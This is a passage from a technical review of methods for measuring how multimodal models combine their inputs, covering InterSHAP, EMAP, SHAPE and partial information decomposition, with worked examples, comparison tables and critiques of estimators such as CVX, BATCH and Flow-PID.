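| Score | Uniqueness, exact rule | Uniqueness, network | Synergy, exact rule | Synergy, network | Redundancy, network | Random, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global InterSHAP | 0.0 | 0.2 | 99.7 | 98.0 | 38.6 | 57.8 |
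| Local InterSHAP | 1.8 | 3.4 | 96.9 | 85.8 | 37.3 | 40.0 |
| PID | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| EMAP | 0 | 0 | 49.1 | 43.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| SHAPE | 1.6 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 27.6 | −47.1 | 15.1 |

Every score is higher on the synergy data than on the uniqueness data, and global InterSHAP comes closest to the expected values of 100% and 0%. This is good evidence that global InterSHAP can distinguish no interaction from almost complete interaction. The redundancy and random columns are harder to judge, because nobody knows how much interaction those networks should have.

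PID gives the random data a higher synergy score (0.48) than the synergy data (0.39). Wenderoth and colleagues attribute the high value on random data to the network learning synergistic relationships, which may be true. But it can hardly have learned more synergy than XOR has. With two fair bits, neither bit alone helps predict the XOR, but together they determine it completely. XOR therefore has 1 bit of synergy, the most that any yes-or-no prediction can have. The estimate of 0.39 must be far too low, and the ranking probably comes from the estimator rather than the networks.

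EMAP is close to zero on both the redundancy and random data, but for different reasons. On the redundancy data, most of the interaction doesn't change the network's decisions. On the random data, the network's F1 is 50.0, no better than chance, so it has no above-chance performance to lose when the interaction is removed.

SHAPE's odd values largely follow from its formula. The team used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes, so that rare and common classes count equally. Always guessing one of two equally common classes gives a macro F1 of 33.3. The exact XOR rule gets 100 with both modalities and about 50 with either one alone, so a perfect XOR model should have a SHAPE value of about 100 − 50 − 50 + 33.3 = 33.3. The reported value is 33.1.

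The −47.1 arises in the same way as the earlier −50 for copied inputs. The network's F1 on the redundancy data was 97.4, so its F1 must have averaged about 89 when one modality or the other was all zeros.

InterSHAP gives different results for the same network. In Wenderoth and colleagues' breakdown, the average probability of the predicted class rises from 0.5 to 0.98. The first modality accounts for 0.27 of the rise, the second for 0.03, and the interaction for 0.19. The interaction is positive here but negative in SHAPE, probably because the two methods mask inputs differently. Masking with zeros adds nothing that conflicts with the remaining copy, whereas an input from another example often conflicts with it. This is another reason not to read the sign of an interaction as synergy or redundancy.

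InterSHAP varied greatly with the point at which the network joined its modalities. On the synergy data, it was 98.0% with early fusion, 94.8% with intermediate fusion and 0.5% with late fusion, which joined the modalities just before the output layer. The late-fusion network also failed to learn the task, with an F1 of 49.7. On the redundancy data, the scores were 38.6%, 47.2% and 1.1%, respectively. Late fusion allowed little interaction, so a valid measure should give it low scores.

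### Blood cells and intensive-care patients

Wenderoth and colleagues then applied all four scores to two medical datasets. The first has 7,132 blood-forming cells from three donors, with measurements of 140 proteins and the activity of 4,000 genes (RNA). The task is to identify each cell as one of four types. The second, MIMIC-III, has records of 36,212 intensive-care stays, with five fixed facts such as age and 12 bodily measurements taken hourly for a day. One task is to predict whether the patient has a diagnosis from a group of ICD-9 codes that covers tumours. The other is to predict when the patient will die, in six categories.

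The team compared two models on MIMIC-III. The baseline network joins the features from the two modalities, while MVAE encodes each modality as a probability distribution and multiplies the distributions.

| Task and model | InterSHAP (%) | PID | EMAP | SHAPE | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type, early fusion | 1.9 | 0.08 | 0 | 1.0 | 71.3 |
| Cell type, intermediate fusion | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.7 | 65.0 |
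| Cell type, late fusion | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 45.4 |
| Diagnosis, baseline | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.2 | 56.8 |
| Diagnosis, MVAE | 6.8 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 58.0 |
| Mortality, baseline | 11.0 | 0.10 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 15.5 |
| Mortality, MVAE | 12.3 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 15.7 |

On MIMIC-III, MVAE had more interaction than the baseline, according to both the paper's numbers and its main text. The caption for these results states the reverse. The difference in InterSHAP is clear only on the diagnosis task. On mortality, it is small compared with the variation between runs (12.3 ± 2.8 against 11.0 ± 0.5).

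InterSHAP and PID rank the seven models in the same order, apart from ties in PID. This is somewhat reassuring, since the two scores work so differently. But from the lowest model to the highest, InterSHAP rises about thirtyfold and PID less than twofold.

The MIMIC-III models also performed poorly. On the diagnosis task, a model using only one modality had an F1 of 80.7, far above either multimodal model. On mortality, always predicting the most common category, which covers 76% of patients, would give a macro F1 of about 14.4, and the multimodal models barely beat that. Their 11% to 12% of interaction therefore describes how these networks compute their outputs, not whether predicting death requires combining the two kinds of record.

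Low scores also occur outside medicine. In *MSCR*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) report global InterSHAP scores between 4.7% and 18.2% for models that classify emotions, events and actions from video with sound.

### Rare cell types

The overall score of 1.9% for the best cell model hides large differences between cell types. Wenderoth and colleagues broke down the average probability of the predicted class for each type:

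| Predicted type | Share of cells | Starting probability | RNA | Protein | Interaction | Interaction as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erythrocyte progenitor | 49.8% | 0.513 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0 | about 0% |
| Neutrophil progenitor | 43.7% | 0.444 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Monocyte progenitor | 5.1% | 0.036 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 13% |
| B-cell progenitor | 1.4% | 0.007 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 87% |

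They conclude that predictions for the rare types depend largely on interaction. That fits the B cells but not the monocytes, where RNA alone contributes five times as much as interaction. The B-cell figure also comes from few cells. The dataset has only 97 B cells, so a test set with 15% of the data should contain about 15.

Some of the B-cell interaction may come from converting additive evidence into probabilities, as in the earlier logistic example. Suppose a model starts with −5 units of evidence for a rare type, and each modality adds 2.5. The probability is then 0.007 with neither modality, 0.076 with one and 0.5 with both, close to the starting and final values for B cells. The second difference is 0.355 and each main effect is 0.069, so InterSHAP is 72% even though the evidence is additive. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*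 avoids a similar problem by using the logarithm of a patient's predicted risk.

This could also help to explain why EMAP detected no interaction in the cell models. If the networks mostly add up evidence, applying EMAP to the raw scores, as Hessel and Lee do, would leave the predictions unchanged, while InterSHAP would still detect interaction in the probabilities. Wenderoth and colleagues suggest that the rare cell types have too little effect on overall performance, but macro F1 gives all four types equal weight, so B cells count for a quarter of it despite being 1.4% of the data.

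### Three or more modalities

InterSHAP works with any number of modalities, although the number of coalitions doubles with each added modality, from 4 for two modalities to 1,024 for ten. Wenderoth and colleagues tested it on versions of HD-XOR with three and four modalities. On the uniqueness data, the InterSHAP score stayed close to zero, at 0.6% with three modalities and 1.2% with four. On the redundancy data, it was 51.9% and 40.2%. On the synergy data, it fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four.

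They offer two reasons, and concede that the score itself might also be the cause. First, if XOR is defined as true only when exactly one bit is 1, then a 1 in two modalities is enough to make the label false, whatever the others contain. Versions of the dataset with more modalities therefore have less synergy. Second, the network may not have learned all of the interaction, since its F1 fell from over 92 with two modalities to 79.2 with three and 76.4 with four.

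Another reason is that the formula gives lower scores to interactions that involve more modalities. Wenderoth and colleagues do not mention this, and the following calculation is not theirs. Suppose the output is 1 when all M modalities are present and 0 otherwise, so that it is entirely due to interaction.

- A modality changes the output only if it arrives last, so its Shapley value is 1/M.
- For each pair, the second difference is 1 when all the other modalities are present and 0 in every other case. The index gives that one case a weight of 1/(2(M − 1)). The grid has M(M − 1) such entries, which add up to M/2.
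- Each main effect is the Shapley value minus the modality's M − 1 interaction entries, or 1/M − 1/2. The absolute main effects add up to M/2 − 1.

The score is therefore

InterSHAP = (M/2) / (M/2 + M/2 − 1) = M / (2(M − 1))

This share is 100% for two modalities, 75% for three and 67% for four, and it approaches 50% as M grows. It falls because the index divides a joint effect among pairs, as *InstaSHAP* describes. With three modalities, the pairs receive 1.5 in total, although the output rises by only 1. The main effects must be negative to bring the sum back to 1, and InterSHAP counts their absolute values as if the modalities had effects of their own.

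A model can score above these figures. A three-modality model, for example, can score 100% if its modalities interact only in pairs, with no main effects and no three-way effect. The network scored 88.8%, which is above 75%, so its output must have included something other than a pure three-way interaction.

How much of the fall the formula explains depends on which rule produced the labels, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The text and the code for the exact rule use "exactly one bit is 1", but the data-generating procedure combines the bits by repeated XOR, which gives "an odd number of bits are 1". The two rules are the same for two bits but not for three. Under the odd-number rule, knowing only some of the bits does not help predict the label, so the formula above applies. Under the exactly-one rule, one can compute the global score of an exact model by averaging over every combination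 of bits.

| Modalities | Network (measured) | Exact model, odd number of 1s | Exact model, exactly one 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 88.8% | 75% | 92% |
| 4 | 64.1% | 67% | 88% |

If the labels followed the "exactly one" rule, the lower synergy and the formula together explain most of the fall with three modalities, but not the much larger fall with four. Weaker learning would have to explain most of the rest. If the labels followed the odd-number rule, the synergy did not decline, and a perfect network would have scored about as low with four modalities as the real network did.

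In either case, scores from models with different numbers of modalities are not comparable. With three modalities, a score of 75% could mean that the output is entirely a three-way interaction, or that a quarter of it comes from main effects. Wenderoth and colleagues suggest trying other interaction indices, such as Faith-SHAP and Shapley-Taylor, which divide joint effects differently.

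## Partial information decomposition: the definition and its rivals

EMAP and InterSHAP depend on how a model responds to mismatched or masked inputs. Partial information decomposition (PID) avoids this problem because it needs only the probabilities of the combinations that occur. But it requires a definition of redundancy, and researchers have proposed conflicting ones since 2010.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced PID, including the three equations given earlier that link its four parts to mutual information. Rearranging them expresses everything else in terms of R:

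U₁ = I(X₁; Y) − R

U₂ = I(X₂; Y) − R

S = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + R

One more number therefore determines the whole decomposition, and a measure that overstates redundancy by 0.1 bits also overstates synergy by 0.1 bits and understates each kind of uniqueness by the same amount.

### Williams and Beer's measure of redundancy

Two modalities can provide equal amounts of information on average, but about different outcomes. Williams and Beer therefore defined redundancy one outcome at a time. They started with specific information, the average amount by which seeing X reduces the surprise of an outcome y:

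I(Y = y; X) = Σ p(x | y) [log₂ 1/p(y) − log₂ 1/p(y | x)]

For each outcome they took the smaller of the two modalities' amounts, and then averaged over outcomes:

R = Σ p(y) min{ I(Y = y; X₁), I(Y = y; X₂) }

One of their examples has three equally likely outcomes, which could be diagnoses A, B and C. One test shows whether the patient has A, and another shows whether the patient has B. Each provides 0.92 bits about the diagnosis on average. If the patient has A, the test for B only rules out B, which reduces the surprise from 1.58 bits to 1. The test for A does the same if the patient has B, and both do if the patient has C. The smaller of the two tests' contributions is always 0.58 bits, so R = 0.58. Each test also has 0.33 bits of uniqueness, and the remaining 0.33 bits are synergy, because it takes both tests to confirm C.

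The measure does worse on a simpler example, the two-bit copy, where X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and the target is the pair, Y = (X₁, X₂). Each of the four outcomes has a surprise of 2 bits, and seeing either input reduces it to 1 bit. Each input therefore provides 1 bit about every outcome, so R = 1. The equations then give no uniqueness and 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit of synergy. Yet it is hard to see what information the inputs share, since X₁ reveals only the first bit of the target and X₂ only the second.

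Harder, Salge and Polani criticised the measure in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012). According to *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025), their objection was that the measure does not distinguish inputs that carry the same information from inputs that only carry the same amount. They proposed the identity axiom, which says that if the target is the pair of inputs, redundancy should equal the mutual information between the inputs, and so should be zero for two independent bits.

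### The Bertschinger definition

Multimodal research, including the work of Liang and colleagues, mostly uses a later definition from *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013), which starts from uniqueness. Suppose Alice sees X₁, Bob sees X₂, and each chooses an action whose reward depends on Y. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains that if Alice has unique information, she "must be able to prove" it, meaning that there must be some set of actions and rewards for which she earns more than Bob on average.

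Alice's earnings depend on how X₁ relates to Y, and Bob's on how X₂ relates to Y. The relationship between X₁ and X₂ doesn't affect either person's earnings, because neither sees the other's input. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore require uniqueness to depend only on p(x₁, y) and p(x₂, y). Redundancy then also depends only on these two distributions, since R = I(X₁; Y) − U₁. Only synergy may depend on how the two modalities occur together, which is called their coupling.

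Now consider the set Δ of all distributions q that keep each modality's joint distribution with the target:

q(x₁, y) = p(x₁, y) and q(x₂, y) = p(x₂, y)

R, U₁ and U₂ are the same throughout this set, so the total information varies only because synergy does. The team also assumes that at least one distribution in the set has no synergy. Otherwise, one could sometimes detect synergy without ever observing the two modalities together. The smallest total in the set must then be R + U₁ + U₂, and synergy is whatever the real distribution has beyond that:

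S = I_p(X₁, X₂; Y) − min I_q(X₁, X₂; Y)

R = max I_q(X₁; X₂; Y)

U₁ = min I_q(X₁; Y | X₂)

U₂ = min I_q(X₂; Y | X₁)

Each minimum or maximum is over Δ, and the same q achieves all four. I_q(X₁; Y | X₂) is the information X₁ adds about Y for someone who already knows X₂. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) states that no other non-negative decomposition meets both requirements.

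For the two-bit copy, Y determines both inputs, so Δ contains only the real distribution. This gives R = 0, U₁ = U₂ = 1 and S = 0, in line with the identity axiom. A table in the 2013 paper lists 1 bit of synergy for this case, but the paper's proof gives 0.

### AND and XOR

In the earlier AND example, X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits, and Y is 1 only when both are 1. The inputs determine Y, so together they provide all 0.811 bits of its entropy. If X₁ is 0, Y must be 0. If X₁ is 1, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing X₁ therefore leaves an average of half a bit of uncertainty about Y, so X₁ alone provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, and by symmetry so does X₂.

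The distributions in Δ differ only in a number α between 0 and ¼:

| X₁ | X₂ | Y | Real probability | Probability under q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ + α |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ − α |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ − α |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | α |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

Changing α affects how often the inputs agree, but not how either one relates to Y. For example, X₁ and Y are both 0 with probability ½ whatever α is. The derivative of the total information with respect to α is log₂ [α / (¼ + α)], which is always negative, so the minimum is at α = ¼. There the inputs are always equal, and seeing the second adds nothing to seeing the first. The total is then 0.311 bits, the same as for one input. This gives

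S = 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits

R = 0.311 + 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.311 bits

U₁ = U₂ = 0.311 − 0.311 = 0

XOR is easier to decompose. Each input alone is independent of Y, so Δ includes the distribution in which X₁, X₂ and Y are independent fair coin tosses. The inputs provide no information about Y in that distribution but 1 bit in the real one, so S = 1 and the other parts are zero.

### Synergy without functional interaction

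Synergy can arise without functional interaction, as in the earlier example of a model that adds two bits. Noisy measurements are a more practical example. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, consider a fair bit Y and two copies of it, each wrong 10% of the time. Each copy alone provides 0.531 bits of information about Y. If the errors always coincide, the second copy adds nothing, and all 0.531 bits are redundant. If the errors are independent, the two copies together provide 0.742 bits. Each copy still relates to Y in the same way as the other, so the Bertschinger definition gives no uniqueness and 0.531 bits of redundancy. The remaining 0.211 bits must be synergy.

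But the ideal model for two independent readings is additive, because each reading shifts the log-odds of Y by the same amount whatever the other reading is. Synergy can therefore arise simply because two noisy measurements predict Y better than one. This is likely to be common in medicine, where different tests often measure the same condition with different errors.

Tian and Shamai (2025) offer an interpretation of this in *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain*. A transmitter sends a signal Y, which reaches one receiver as X₁ and another as X₂, and each receiver has to decode its own message. Whether a receiver succeeds depends only on its own channel, so a limit on the receivers' combined rate for one distribution in Δ applies to every distribution in Δ. Without cooperation, their combined rate therefore cannot exceed the smallest total information of any distribution in Δ. If they pool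 their signals, they can reach I_p(X₁, X₂; Y). The gain from cooperation is thus at least S, and exactly S when the signals are Gaussian.

This gives synergy a concrete meaning, and the 0.211 bits are a real benefit of having both copies. But people usually mean something else when they ask whether a network combines its modalities.

### Rival measures

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches to PID and find no consensus on which is best. For two modalities, requiring all four parts to be non-negative limits how much these approaches can disagree about redundancy. Redundancy must be at least the three-way information, R − S, when that is positive, and at least zero otherwise. It cannot exceed the information that the weaker modality provides alone.

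Van Santen and colleagues place several measures within this range. Hi-Fi, which began as a method for ranking input features, always gives the least redundancy and synergy. Minimum mutual information (MMI) always gives the most, because it counts all the information the weaker modality provides as also present in the stronger one. I_dep, which is based on maximum-entropy models, falls between Hi-Fi and the Bertschinger definition.

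Another measure, shared exclusions, defines redundancy as the information in what both observers know, and it allows negative values. Suppose both bits of an XOR are 0. Alice and Bob each know that at least one bit is 0, which leaves three equally likely combinations. Only one of them gives the correct output, 0, so this shared knowledge lowers the probability of that output from ½ to ⅓. The redundancy is log₂ (⅔) = −0.58 bits, which Matthias and colleagues interpret as misinformation.

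The table shows redundancy and synergy in bits. The AND values for shared exclusions come from applying the same calculation to each of the four input pairs.

| Measure | AND: R | AND: S | XOR: R | XOR: S | Copy: R | Copy: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I_dep | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bertschinger | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Williams–Beer | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
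| MMI | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.12 | 0.31 | −0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

All non-negative measures give the same answer on XOR, the most popular test case, because neither input alone provides any information about the output. XOR therefore can't be used to choose among them. On AND, the Bertschinger synergy is more than twice the Hi-Fi synergy. Van Santen and colleagues consider both ends of the range defensible, because the three mutual informations do not determine whether the 0.311 bits in each input are the same information.

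The same check can be done on real data. If the mutual informations implied by Liang and colleagues' estimates for the MUStARD sarcasm videos are accurate, synergy could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.31 bits under a non-negative PID. Sarcasm would therefore involve synergy under any such PID, but their estimate of 0.30 bits is close to the maximum.

### Axioms that conflict

Researchers have tried to settle which redundancy measure to use by listing properties that a good one should have. Williams and Beer required that redundancy not depend on the order of the sources (the inputs), that it not rise when another source is added, and that the redundancy of a single source equal its mutual information with the target. Few people object to these requirements, but many measures satisfy them, and stronger requirements conflict.

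Rauh and colleagues proved that the identity axiom rules out a non-negative decomposition with three sources. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, let X₃ be their XOR, and let the target be all three. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target is a relabelled version of any pair. The two bits in each pair are independent, so by the identity axiom no two sources share any information about the target. Each source therefore provides 1 bit about the target that neither of the others provides on its own, which adds up to 3 bits. But the total is only 2 bits, so some part of the decomposition must be negative.

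This conflict does not arise with two sources, where the Bertschinger definition satisfies the identity axiom and never gives negative values. Most multimodal studies compare two modalities, so the conflict does not affect them. For more than two modalities, Bertschinger and colleagues suggest measuring the uniqueness of one modality relative to all the others combined, which requires only the two-source definition.

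Matthias and colleagues proved a more general result that applies even to two sources. No PID can have all three of these properties:

- Every part is non-negative.
- Relabelling the values of a source or the target changes nothing.
- Redundancy obeys a chain rule: redundancy about a two-part target equals redundancy about one part plus redundancy about the other once the first is known.

The proof uses two independent fair bits, X₁ and X₂, as sources and (X₁, X₁ XOR X₂) as the target, and shows that R depends on which part of the target is considered first. If X₁ comes first, the sources share no information about it, because X₂ provides none. Once X₁ is known, seeing it again adds nothing about the XOR, so the sources share nothing there either, and R = 0. If the XOR comes first, the sources again share nothing, because neither bit alone provides any information about it. But once the XOR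 is known, each bit reveals X₁, so the sources share 1 bit and R = 1.

The Bertschinger definition gives up the chain rule, which Matthias and colleagues think can be acceptable if the measure has a convincing practical interpretation. As a result, redundancy can fall when the target becomes more detailed. The two inputs to AND have 0.311 bits of redundancy about the output, but none about the output and inputs together. This is awkward because, as Liardi and colleagues recount, Bertschinger and others had made a similar objection to Williams and Beer's measure.

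Rauh and colleagues defend the result with the earlier decision problems. Alice and Bob do equally well if rewards depend only on the AND, but if rewards can depend on the individual bits, each knows something useful that the other does not. Rauh and colleagues therefore see the AND function as turning unique information into shared information. The defence seems reasonable, but it means that PID values, including synergy, can change with how detailed the labels are. Suppose words and voice can each be friendly or unfriendly, all four combinations are equally likely, and sarcasm occurs exactly when the two differ. There is then 1 bit of synergy if the label records only sarcasm, but none if it also records the tone of each.

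In *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) argue that no choice of axioms can make PID work for three or more sources. With three sources, PID has 18 parts, but mutual information gives only seven equations. In the three-bit example, each source shares 1 bit with the other two combined. That makes three parts of 1 bit each, but any two of those bits determine the third, and a list of separate amounts cannot show this dependence. Lyu et al. construct two systems with identical parts but different total information. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) contains an earlier version of the result.

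Lyu and colleagues conclude that a decomposition must also describe relations between its parts. Matthias and colleagues reply that if the parts no longer add up to the mutual information, it is unclear why anyone should still call them redundancy, uniqueness and synergy. Neither position provides a ready-made method for three modalities.

### Changing the coordinates

PID also depends on how one divides the input into two sources. Liang and colleagues show this with a million points sampled in a plane. Half the points form a round Gaussian cloud centred at a point μ, the other half form an identical cloud centred at −μ, and the target is which cloud a point belongs to. They estimated the PID twice under the Bertschinger definition, once with the horizontal and vertical coordinates as the two sources and once with polar coordinates, where the angle specifies a line through the origin and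 the distance, which can be negative, specifies a position along it.

In horizontal and vertical coordinates, uniqueness dominates when the centres lie on one of the axes, and redundancy and synergy are highest when they lie on a 45-degree diagonal. The best classifier for diagonal centres just adds the two coordinates, so this is another case of synergy without functional interaction.

In polar coordinates, redundancy is zero and the angle has no unique information, because it gives only a line through the origin and not which side a point is on. When the centres are close to the vertical axis, almost all the information is unique to the distance, whose sign shows whether the point is in the upper or lower half. When they are on the horizontal axis, by symmetry neither the angle nor the distance is informative alone, so all the information is synergistic. In the original coordinates, all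 the information about those same points is unique to the horizontal coordinate. The change of coordinates therefore turns pure uniqueness into pure synergy without changing the total information.

This is consistent with the relabelling property, because relabelling changes each source separately, whereas polar coordinates mix the two original sources. Such mixing is rarely a concern for raw data, where it is clear which part of the input is the image and which is the text. But researchers usually apply PID to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes from its inputs.

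If each modality has its own lossless encoder, the embeddings have the same PID as the raw inputs. Real encoders lose information, and the PID of the embeddings depends on what they lose. An encoder trained to predict an XOR label from one bit may discard that bit, because it doesn't help predict the label on its own, and the synergy would then fall from 1 bit to 0. If both inputs contain the same fact but only one embedding preserves it, that information changes from redundant to unique.

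Embeddings are even harder to interpret when they are taken after the modalities have exchanged information. Rauh and colleagues show that the 1 bit of synergy in XOR disappears if one source also includes the other's bit. Something similar can happen in a transformer, where the vectors at image positions may already contain information from the text. If only the image vectors contain the answer to an XOR question, that information counts as unique to the image, and if the text vectors contain it too, it counts as redundant. A network could therefore combine its modalities perfectly and still show no synergy in its later layers.

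## Estimating synergy and redundancy from high-dimensional data

The Bertschinger definition requires the probability of every combination of inputs and label. Researchers can estimate these probabilities by counting when the inputs are two bits and the label is yes or no, since there are only eight combinations, but a photograph or a sentence rarely occurs twice in a dataset. Liang and colleagues proposed two methods for such data. CVX sorts each modality into a few groups and calculates synergy and redundancy exactly for the groups. BATCH trains neural networks to approximate them without grouping. A later method transforms the data so that formulas for Gaussian variables apply.

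All three look for the distribution that keeps each modality's relationship with the label but has the smallest total information, I_min. The four parts then follow:

R = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) − I_min

U₁ = I_min − I(X₂; Y)

U₂ = I_min − I(X₁; Y)

S = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I_min

If the estimate of I_min is too high, redundancy and synergy come out too low and uniqueness too high.

### CVX

For most datasets, the team compressed each modality and sorted its examples into 20 clusters. They then estimated a table of probabilities by counting how often each pair of clusters occurred with each label. A solver then found a second table that minimised the total information while keeping p(x₁, y) and p(x₂, y) as observed.

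Because these constraints also fix the label frequencies, minimising the information is the same as maximising H(Y | X₁, X₂), the uncertainty about the label that remains once both clusters are known. The problem is convex, so every local optimum is also a global one. CVX can handle about 100 values per modality and label.

The solution is exact for the clusters but not for the original data, because clustering discards differences within each cluster. In one test, a simulated robot arm pushed a puck, and the task was to locate the puck from camera images and force readings. The images were the best single predictor. BATCH estimated their uniqueness at 1.79 bits, but CVX estimated it at only 0.03 bits.

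Clustering can also create synergy. Suppose the first modality records two independent bits, a and b, the second records only b, and the label is a. The one bit of information about the label is then unique to the first modality. If clustering the first modality preserves only whether a and b match, neither modality predicts the label alone, but together they determine it, so the unique bit becomes synergy.

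### BATCH, step by step

1. Train one classifier on each modality and a third on both, then freeze them.
2. Take a batch of 256 examples. For each possible label y, two small networks, f₁ and f₂, turn every input from their own modality into a vector.
3. Combine every first input with every second input, including those from different examples: A[i, j, y] = exp( f₁(x₁ᵢ, y) · f₂(x₂ⱼ, y) ). This gives a 256 × 256 matrix of positive numbers for each label.
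4. Rescale the rows and columns of each matrix in turn until their totals match the predictions of the single-modality classifiers. This is Sinkhorn's algorithm.
5. Treat the result as a probability distribution, compute its total information, and adjust f₁ and f₂ to reduce it. Repeat with new batches.
6. Use the final total as I_min, take the other three informations from the frozen classifiers, and calculate R, U₁, U₂ and S.

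For a small example, suppose half of all patients are ill and two tests are each wrong 20% of the time. A batch has one positive and one negative result on each test. A positive result means an 80% chance of illness, and each row represents half the batch, so the row totals for "ill" must be 0.40 and 0.10. If every entry starts at 1, Sinkhorn's algorithm gives this matrix for "ill":

| | Test 2 positive | Test 2 negative | Row total |
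|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 positive | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Test 1 negative | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Column total | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The matrix for "healthy" is the mirror image, and the two together give 0.46 bits of information about the illness. Training then shifts the probability towards the diagonal, where the tests always agree. The total falls to 0.28 bits, the same as for one test, and cannot go lower. Uniqueness is therefore zero, and R = 0.28. If the tests' errors are in fact independent, a good classifier given both results obtains 0.46 bits, so S = 0.46 − 0.28 = 0.18.

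### Sources of error in BATCH

If the classifier that uses both modalities is weak, it lowers only the synergy estimate. In the example, a classifier that obtained 0.36 bits instead of 0.46 would lower S from 0.18 to 0.08. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend trying more complex models until S stops increasing.

That advice is risky unless the single-modality classifiers improve too. A better multimodal classifier may only be better at extracting information from the image, and BATCH would count that improvement as synergy. Comparing an interactive model with a linear one has the same weakness, as the EMAP results on Twitter sentiment showed.

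The single-modality classifiers also have to agree on the proportion of each label in a batch. If one predicts that 60% of the batch is ill and the other predicts 50%, no matrix can match both sets of totals.

The batch size matters because BATCH can pair inputs only within a batch. An input may have no good partner among the other 255, which tends to leave I_min too high. Networks that are too simple or trained too little have the same effect. The team reports that the results are not sensitive to the training settings as long as training converges.

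### The Gaussian method

*Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) presents Flow-PID, a method that first makes the data approximately Gaussian. For Gaussian variables, mutual information depends only on variances and covariances, which are much easier to estimate than a full distribution.

The method uses normalising flows, which are neural networks that can be run backwards to recover their input exactly. A separate flow transforms each of X₁, X₂ and Y. Because each transformation is reversible and applies to only one variable, the PID stays the same. The method trains the flows by maximum likelihood so that the transformed X₁ and Y are jointly Gaussian, and so are the transformed X₂ and Y.

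Each modality is then a linear function of the target plus noise:

X₁ = H₁Y + n₁ and X₂ = H₂Y + n₂

Each modality's relationship with Y determines H₁, H₂ and the variance of each noise term, leaving only the correlation between the two noises to choose. The Thin-PID algorithm adjusts this correlation by gradient descent to minimize the total information.

Suppose Y and both noises have variance 1 and H₁ = H₂ = 1. Each modality alone provides ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. The two together provide the least information when the noises are identical, because the second modality then adds nothing, so R = 0.5 and there is no uniqueness. If the noises are actually independent, the total is ½ log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits, so S = 0.29.

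Thin-PID searches only Gaussian distributions, although the definition allows any distribution with the right pairs. Researchers had not known whether this restriction could miss the minimum. Zhao and colleagues proved that it cannot. In outline:

- Take any allowed distribution q and the Gaussian distribution with the same means and covariances. The Gaussian is also allowed, because those numbers completely determine the two Gaussian pairs.
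- Under q, predict Y from X₁ and X₂ with the best linear formula. The uncertainty about Y given both inputs is at most the entropy of the prediction error.
- A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given covariance. The error's entropy under q is therefore at most its entropy under the Gaussian, which is exactly the Gaussian's uncertainty about Y given both inputs.

So the Gaussian always leaves at least as much uncertainty about Y, and hence has no more total information than q.

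On Gaussian data, Thin-PID's errors were below 10⁻¹². Flow-PID was less accurate on Gaussian data that had been distorted with invertible nonlinear functions, which leave the true PID unchanged. It recovered between 44% and 78% of the synergy. In the largest test, with 100 and 60 dimensions, it estimated 4.34 bits of redundancy and 0.25 bits of synergy, compared with true values of 5.71 and 0.57.

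### Tests on artificial data

CVX and BATCH both gave the correct PID for AND, OR and XOR. For a harder test, Liang and colleagues generated three random 50-dimensional vectors, one for each modality and one shared by both. They made each modality's input by mixing its own vector with the shared one. To test redundancy, they made the label depend on the shared vector; to test uniqueness, on one modality's own vector; and to test synergy, on both modalities' own vectors. Zhao and colleagues later ran Flow-PID on data of the same design.

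| Data | Method | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | CVX | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| | BATCH | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| | Flow-PID | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | "Truth" | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unique to first | CVX | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.05 |
| | BATCH | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| | Flow-PID | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| | "Truth" | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Synergistic | CVX | 0.07 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
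| | BATCH | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
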